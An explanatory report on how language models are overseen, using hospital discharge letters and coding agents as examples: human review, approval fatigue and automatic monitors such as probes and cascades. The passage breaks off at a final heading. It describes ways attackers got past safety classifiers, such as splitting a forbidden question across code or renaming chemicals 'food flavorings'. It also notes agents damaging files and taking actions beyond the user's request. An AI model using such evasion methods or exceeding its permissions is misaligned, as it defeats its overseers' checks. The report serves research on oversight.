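# Oversight and monitoring of language models, and how model scope and size affect them

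## What are oversight, scope and size?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer questions, write software and draft documents, but some of what the models produce is wrong or harmful. Oversight means finding these faults and acting on them. People check what a model produces, programs monitor it while it runs, and investigators test it for problems that everyday use would not reveal.

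The difficulty of oversight and monitoring may depend on a model's scope and size, which are easy to confuse. Scope is the range of tasks that a model, or the system around it, can perform or has permission to perform. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Size does not determine scope, since a small model may attempt almost any task and software may restrict a very large one to a single task.

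### How developers build and release a model

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections from each layer to the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of these connections whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Each connection's strength is called a weight, and weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and 0.1. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products to get 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, and passes the result on. (A real unit also adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total.) The 0.5 and the 0.1 are parameters, which stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The 1.3 is an activation, which changes with the input. Some monitors read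 activations because they form a running trace of what the model is computing.

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, which takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to make the model helpful and to discourage dangerous answers, and a later owner can use it to adapt the model to a particular job. Many recent models also learn to write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The result is usually a general-purpose model, which can attempt any task described to it in ordinary language.

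Developers must combine a model with other software to make a system that customers can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to the model GPT-5. To deploy a model, the provider either keeps it on its own computers and lets customers send requests over a network, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. This choice matters a good deal for oversight, because a provider that hosts its model can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights after their release.

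### A hospital and its discharge letters

A hospital might want a language model to draft its discharge letters (also called discharge summaries). A discharge letter tells a patient's next doctor the diagnosis, the hospital's treatment and what should happen now. Writing one means searching through admission notes, ward-round entries and test results. About 80% of this material is free text, according to a figure that Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) cite in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*.

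The draft can fail in two ways that matter to the patient, which *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines by comparison with a reference text. An omission leaves out something that safe care requires, and a hallucination adds clinical information that the reference neither contains nor implies. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 machine-written letters with the doctors' own at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. The clinicians who rated the letters reported no hallucinations, but they scored twenty of the machine-written letters 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Half of those twenty omitted the clinical course, and nearly half omitted the plan for managing the patient.

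### Supervision, monitoring and audits

People supervise the model one letter at a time. A doctor reads each draft before it leaves the hospital and can correct, discard or replace it. In routine use at Groningen, clinicians must review and edit what the tool produces. The supervisor is often the user. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which the 11 people using the summarising tool were the attending physicians on an inpatient unit. Review can improve on a raw draft. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial with simulated cases, discharge summaries from clinicians working with a model averaged 7.8 out of 10 for overall quality, higher than those from clinicians alone or the model alone. But correcting a letter doesn't change the model,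 which may leave out the same thing again.

Continuous monitoring lasts as long as the model is in use, and a program usually does most of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, operators can monitor a system's hardware, its users' behaviour, its inputs and outputs, its internal computations or its chain of thought. They can respond by logging, filtering or altering what they see, flagging it for a person, or shutting the system down. Which responses are useful depends on when the monitoring happens. If a model writes letters, a monitor that checks each one before it is sent can block it, but one that checks the day's letters overnight can only raise an alarm. Staff may then send corrections, or roll the system back to an earlier version if an update caused the fault.

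Hospitals could already build such monitors for discharge letters. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, used 1,876 summaries graded by clinicians to train models that identify good content, and a hospital could use a similar model to grade machine-written drafts. Relying on users to report faults seems riskier. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a European university hospital that began with 28 physicians and grew to 1,028 users over the next five months. Voluntary feedback declined as use became routine, which Yuksel takes as a reason to add automated monitoring.

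An audit is generally a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets some standard, conducted by insiders or an independent third party. Unlike monitoring, it has a beginning and an end. Language model researchers also use the word for a bounded search for faults or hidden behaviour in a model, in which the auditors' access is stated and the result is reported. Auditors with black-box access see only the model's inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine its internals.

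The Groningen evaluation is much like an audit, although Mehri and colleagues call it a validation study. They took letters from a single week and gave each pair to two of eight clinicians, without revealing which letter the machine wrote. Both reviewers trusted the machine's letter in 249 cases, only one did in 34, and neither did in 9. The team could not choose the model, and the supplier of the hospital's record system keeps the exact prompt (the standing instructions to the model) secret, which limits what the hospital could do about a bad result. Audit findings go to people who may be able to delay a launch, order retraining or withdraw a tool, but the audit itself blocks nothing. A hospital in Groningen's position can refuse to use the tool, but replacing or retraining the model is up to its suppliers.

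### Counting catches, false alarms and successful attacks

Suppose the hospital's monitor reads 1,000 letters, of which 20 contain a dangerous error, and flags 16 of those 20. Its recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches, is 16/20, or 80%. Suppose it also flags 49 of the 980 sound letters. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, is then 49/980, or 5%. Even at 5%, about three quarters of the 65 flagged letters that staff have to read are sound, because sound letters far outnumber dangerous ones.

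False positives can also stop a tool from working. At Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London, Carenzo and colleagues sent clinical notes to OpenAI's GPT-4, but the default content filter classed some of the language as violent and blocked the prompts. The team had to set up a custom filter before continuing.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. The attack may be a jailbreak, which is a request worded to make a model break its own safety rules, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the model processes. If testers hide instructions in 200 referral letters and the model follows 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%. An attacker who gets ten tries, each with an independent 15% chance of success, has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Success rates per attempt and per ten attempts can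 therefore differ greatly, and the literature reports both.

The measured success rate of attacks also depends on who decides whether an attack has worked. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 small models with 70 harmful questions and had another language model label each answer safe or unsafe. Any labeling mistakes by that model directly affect the rate.

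### Four meanings of "narrow"

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "narrow AI" only for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. People apply "narrow" more loosely to language models. They may be referring to the number of parameters, the training data, the fine-tuning or the software around the model. The hospital could buy a letter-writing system that is "narrow" in any of these senses.

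The hospital might pick a model with few parameters. Wang and colleagues put the upper limit for a small language model at about 5 billion, and the smallest in their tests has 135 million. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, 5 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Small models are appealing because they are cheap to run and can run on the hospital's own machines. But a small model straight from its developer is normally general-purpose. It will attempt a poem or a fraudulent email as readily as a letter about a hip replacement, though perhaps not very well.

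Or the hospital might commission a model trained only on certain data, such as clinical notes and medical textbooks, with no web forums or computer code. Its limited training data would make it narrow, however many parameters it had. Filtering dangerous material out of a general-purpose model's training data is a milder restriction. Bengio and colleagues judge that this filtering works better for removing a broad domain of knowledge than for removing a particular behaviour.

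A cheaper way to get a task-specific model is to fine-tune an existing one on past letters and the notes behind them. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, fine-tuned Mistral, an open model, on records from the research database MIMIC-III. Mistral was the most promising of the open models they tested, but these still trailed proprietary systems such as GPT-4. All the models in the comparison are now old. Fine-tuning adjusts the pre-trained weights so that the model usually produces letters, but it does not by itself remove the model's ability to produce other things.

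Finally, the hospital can leave a general-purpose model unchanged and restrict it with the surrounding software, as Groningen did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software sends the same prompt for every patient and specialty, attaches documents from one patient's record, and gives the model no access to the internet. Whatever the prompt contains, the model cannot copy from another patient's file, because the software doesn't send that file. The instruction to avoid unsupported inferences is a weaker restriction, because the output may not conform to it.

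A real system can be both small and narrow in scope. *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned solely to write medical notes and runs entirely on the user's device. Fine-tuning markedly reduced major hallucinations and omissions. If a hospital found such a system safer than a large general-purpose one, it would still have to work out whether the size or the specialisation made it safer.

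Narrowness of any kind also does not determine where patients' data go. The assistant in Yuksel's hospital runs on Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, and doctors use it to find information and draft notes. Although it is large and broad in scope, it runs entirely within the hospital's own network.

### The claim that narrower is safer

Many people expect narrower models to be easier to secure, keep private and oversee. In the hospital example, if the software passes the model one record and accepts one letter back, with no access to email or the web, an attacker can steal little and trigger few actions. A small model can run on a computer in the building, so the hospital need not send records to a supplier. People also argue that a tool with one task is easier to assure, because doctors already know what a discharge letter should contain, so auditors can base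 tests on that knowledge and a monitor can flag anything that does not resemble a letter.

These reasons rest on different senses of "narrow". The one about attackers concerns the surrounding software, the one about records concerns size, and the one about testing concerns scope. Four kinds of narrowness and three supposed benefits make twelve separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The benefits can also conflict. Running a small model on a ward laptop keeps records inside the hospital, but Wang and colleagues point out that malicious activity is far harder to track offline than through a cloud service, where requests leave a trail.

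## How well do people supervise language models?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes three positions for a human supervisor. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop monitors for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews totals. In a hospital, for example, a doctor in the loop would read every discharge letter before it leaves, someone on the loop would watch for trouble as the letters go out, and someone over the loop would check the figures each month.

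### What each arrangement costs

Approving each action gives a person the chance to stop every error before it does harm, but the work grows with the number of actions. It is heaviest with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Many agents ask permission before a step that could do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent execute whatever the script contains.

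Some developers have responded by making agents ask for approval less often, so each answer a person gives covers more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that bundle related actions into one request, ask for approval of a whole plan, or interrupt only when an action would leave a sandbox (an isolated area where the agent can do little damage).

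Watching an agent and stepping in when needed avoids constant stops, but it takes attention even when nothing is going wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they supervised this way. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Although 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. This kind of supervision fails when the agent works faster than the person can follow, or when the person's attention drifts and they miss the moment to intervene.

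Reviewing combined results from many actions takes the least effort per action. A hospital might notice from a month's letters that the model often omits the follow-up plan, and ask the supplier to fix it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. It uses data from days or weeks to prevent future harm, so it comes too late for the patients whose letters revealed the problem. It also depends on records that people often don't keep. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited their agents' actions. And a severe but rare fault may barely change a monthly average. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for several layers of oversight at once, with some people correcting single outputs while others follow the system over time.

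### How many errors do reviewers notice?

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but overseers can correct only the errors they notice. A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues comes close to the hospital's situation. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before sending it. They sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), so some of their edits must have left the error in place. They did about as badly with omissions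 as with false statements. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reports.

These replies were open-ended text. Bounded outputs, such as a score or a completed form, can also mislead experts, though they might be easier to check because the reviewer knows exactly what to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI product. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When it was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced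 ones.

Reviewers did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognised a bad rating, they often didn't change their own.

It is a reasonable guess that bounded outputs are easier to check than open text, but none of these studies compares the two on the same material. Reviewers caught 44% of errors in ratings and a quarter to a third of errors in messages, but the reviewers, the subjects and the errors were all different, so the gap may not be due to the type of output.

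Doctors can do much better than Biro's physicians did. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a medical model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists also found that the model corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination.

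### The confirmation-bias experiments

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people time, and in one study money, to judge a model that was usually right about subjects they did not know. Haste is therefore a less likely explanation for any errors they missed. In the first study, 192 participants recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer with a probability, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 freely, and could then revise. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

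Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 still got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

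The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded their own estimate, read a long answer from GPT-4, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth checking. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, but the difference was not significant. A separate group of ten, who had web search but not GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

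After hours of paid research, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer, even if its conclusion was false. The effect persisted even among later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

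Both models are now old, and current ones would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to find. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

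### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) say they gave up reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

Coding agents offer field data on this, because the software can record each answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to an earlier Anthropic study that The Decoder covered. Approving 97% of requests does not prove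 carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no. (They may of course reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.)

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and those who did not (67%). It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice (70%) than among the others (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

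Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command only 13.6% of the time. Their success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is unusually direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, the testers had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic was defending its decision to make an automatic checker the default. That checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Automatic checkers can also do far worse. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three widely used agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request.

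### Why rare errors get through

A reviewer may miss errors because they can't tell good outputs from bad ones, or because they are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these explanations, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight. In this theory, outputs with errors look more suspicious to the reviewer on average than sound outputs, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the threshold is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer objects. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also stops more sound outputs.

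Sensitivity, written d′, follows from the reviewer's recall H and false positive rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area below it. A reviewer who only guesses has a d′ of 0. The experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings, had a d′ of z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13.

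The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it simplifies to:

β = (sound outputs ÷ outputs with errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A reviewer should object to an output when its appearance is more than β times as likely in an output with an error as in a sound one. The threshold β rises as errors become rarer, so the reviewer should approve more outputs.

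Suppose a doctor with a d′ of 1.13 reads 1,000 discharge letters, and that missing a dangerous error is ten times as bad as holding up a sound letter. If 100 letters contain a dangerous error, β is 900/100 × 1/10 = 0.9. If the model improves and only 20 do, β is 980/20 × 1/10 = 4.9. With normal curves of equal width, the best thresholds give these results:

| Letters with a dangerous error | β | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound letters held up |
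|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 74 | 26 | 287 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 49.9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The doctor has the same ability in every row and always sets the best possible threshold. As the model improves, fewer errors reach patients, but the doctor's review contributes less. When two letters in a thousand are dangerous, the doctor might as well approve everything, so a hospital that still counts on the review as its safeguard is relying on a check that no longer works. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds a related pattern in a model of advice-taking, where leaning towards accepting the AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

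Real reviewers shift in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer, which here was wrong. A hospital that adds reviewers and lets the majority decide could have the same problem.

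The threshold can also move for reasons unrelated to risk. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that interface design changed how much evidence reviewers required, even when their accuracy stayed the same, and that experts were affected too. Catch rates alone cannot reveal such a shift. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often its testers blocked harmless commands, so the fall from 17% to 5% could mean that testers were worse at recognizing danger, more willing to approve commands, or both.

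### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

The doctor in the example keeps the same sensitivity throughout. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that sensitivity declines in practice, because using and overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight needs. They give several mechanisms, some better supported by evidence than others.

Approval fatigue has the most direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' accounts and vendors' documents about agents, and Anthropic's experiment and Wu's survey also suggest that it occurs.

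Overseers may also lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what the system is doing and what its current state implies. Much of the evidence for this comes from older research on automation, including work by Endsley and Kiris in 1995 on people who struggle to take over from an automated system, and a later study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. There is also some evidence about agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

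The argument about lost skill goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for exactly the situations in which they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues add recent work on AI, such as an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopy and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. These studies suggest that skills can fade with AI use, but the participants were not overseeing agents, so the studies don't establish how fast skills fade in someone who supervises an agent all day.

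Finally, Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later models may then produce more of these, making careful review even harder.

Agents may be harder to adapt to than search engines were. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be more demanding, but it doesn't show that the damage lasts. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which a break might fix. Lost expertise would be much harder to restore, but the evidence for it is weaker.

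### Remedies and tests

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, ask them what assumptions an approval depends on, and request approval only for decisions that need human judgement. They recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it. Employers can also plant known errors, called canaries, to check whether reviewers catch them, much as airport security inserts images of threats into X-ray scans.

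Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whose work Mitchell and colleagues draw on, found that making people think before accepting AI advice can reduce overreliance, though users may like such systems less. But recording one's own view first is not enough. Everyone in Recchia's second study did so, but they still became more confident in wrong answers. No group skipped this step, so the study did not test whether it helped.

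Having people write permission rules for an agent in advance can make oversight worse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who reviewed each action with people who first wrote rules for what to allow, forbid or ask about. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but people did not answer the remaining requests more carefully. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they still had to decide on, against 40.3% for people who reviewed every action. These percentages overstate the difference because the rules had already blocked some of the actions. Even with the blocked actions included, 60% of overreaching actions (148 of 245) went ahead.

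Planted errors look more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, mixing in some images that came with feedback on the right answer. Among the images without feedback, the share of cancerous cells stayed at 20%. People missed fewer of these cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%. Besides measuring a reviewer's attention, planted errors might therefore make errors seem common enough to look for. That could lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging an error, but it would also lead to more false alarms. The experiment didn't test people reviewing letters or approving an agent's commands, so a hospital would have to test whether the effect carries over.

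## How do automatic monitors work, and how accurate are they?

Automatic monitors can check every conversation without becoming less reliable after many approvals, as a human reviewer might. Most are either a second language model that reads and classifies the text of a conversation, or a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the activations of the model producing the text. Probes need far less computation, but language models handle some kinds of unfamiliar material better, so several large developers combine them. Most published tests concern people who try to misuse a model, for example to break into computers, so they are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would detect other problems, such as a missing diagnosis in a discharge letter.

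### A language model that reads the conversation

To use a language model as a monitor, an operator writes a prompt explaining what counts as harmful and adds the conversation to it. The monitoring model replies with a verdict or a score, and ordinary software reads the reply and blocks the conversation, alerts someone or does nothing. The operator can change what the monitor looks for by rewriting the prompt. But a second model has to process everything the first one does. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost if the two models are about equally capable.

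Developers can also fine-tune a model to act as a monitor. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic generated training examples from a written account of permitted and forbidden content. They trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model sends back.

Attackers got around this pair by making each half of the exchange look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how some attackers scattered a forbidden question across a file of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against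 the new one, or about half as many per query. But the new design cost about 50% more to run.

### A probe on the model's activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of activations for every token. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results. If xⱼ is the list for token j and w is the probe's list of weights, that sum is w·xⱼ. The simplest probe averages it over all n tokens of a text S:

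f(S) = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n

The probe then adds a constant b and applies the function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ:

σ(f(S) + b) > τ

To find w and b, developers run harmful and harmless examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. They do not change the model. They then choose τ using separate examples, facing the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a human reviewer.

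Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* (2025) estimates that they use about a million times less computation than a language model. Probes can also be crude. The study's probe classed the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency", and jokes about serious subjects lowered its scores.

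### Short attacks in long documents

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly when a harmful passage is a small part of a long text. Suppose every token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any text whose average is above 0. If the passage is in a 20-token message, the average is 2 and the probe flags it, but if it is in a 1,000-token document, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses it.

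Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this, because the maximum is 5 in both texts. But a long document has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, the harmful passage still scores 5, while a window with one stray token scoring 5 and nine ordinary tokens scores only −0.4.

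Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, monitoring Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. They trained the probes on attacks, ordinary traffic and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, all in short prompts or multi-turn conversations. The test data included kinds of material that were not in the training data. In some prompts, a harmful request came before, after or between whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other prompts used known jailbreaks, or were attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

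| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe using highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Probe using highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

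The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Averaging missed almost all long attacks. Taking the maximum caught nearly all of them but produced many false alarms, and another version of the maximum probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The window probe, which also learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, avoided both problems. Developers could instead train a probe directly on long prompts, which worked slightly better in this comparison but took 22 times the training resources.

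The window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. It was about as accurate overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed twice as many attacks rewritten as stories. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini service. However, Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the request until it works.

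### Cascades and what they cost

A cascade runs the probe on everything and the language model only on the cases the probe finds hard. The design at Google DeepMind has two thresholds. A conversation that scores below the lower one passes, and one that scores above the upper one gets flagged. The language model decides the rest. The average cost is:

cost per conversation = probe cost + deferred share × classifier cost

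Suppose the language model uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the probe uses 0.0001, and the cascade defers 8% of conversations to the language model. The average is 0.0001 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0801 units per conversation, about a twelfth of the compute needed to send everything to the language model. The language model accounts for almost all of that average, so a probe that used even less compute would save practically nothing.

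The formula assumes that deferred conversations are about as long as the others. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which is possible if the probe mostly defers short prompts. Deferring about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Deferring more cases eventually raised the error again, so the probe's most extreme scores were evidently right in some cases that Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide, so the cascade's improvement may be partly luck.

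Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* also found that a cascade was more accurate than either of its monitors alone. In *CT0* (2026), a cascade saved money but was slightly less accurate than the language model alone. It sent about 34% of requests to the language model and caught 94.4% of harmful ones, with a false positive rate of 14.8%, compared with 96.6% and 14.3% for the language model alone. A cascade can be more accurate than its better monitor only if the two make different mistakes, but it saves money whenever the cheaper one can decide most cases.

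Anthropic's experience shows how much the choice of first-stage monitor matters. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models, in which the smaller used about a third as much compute as the larger and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula, this takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units of compute, 77% of it for the small model. They then switched to a probe for the first stage and a probe combined with a language model for the second, which cut compute to about an eighth. In this design the first stage cannot block anything by itself, so its false alarms use a little extra compute but do not interrupt users.

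The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, which is good evidence of robustness but not proof. Experts outside the testing programme did find such methods for the cascade without probes, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

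The later stages of a cascade can also require a lot of computing. OpenAI monitors its own training and evaluation runs with classifiers that read activations at every token and escalate suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators that use more computing. These examine the model's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The system pages staff about likely violations of critical security boundaries, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

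A cascade can also be built inside a single probe, without a second language model. The probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) first computes the ordinary linear score, then adds terms for combinations of activations only if that score is close to the middle. This matched the accuracy of always computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe.

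### When harmful conversations are rare

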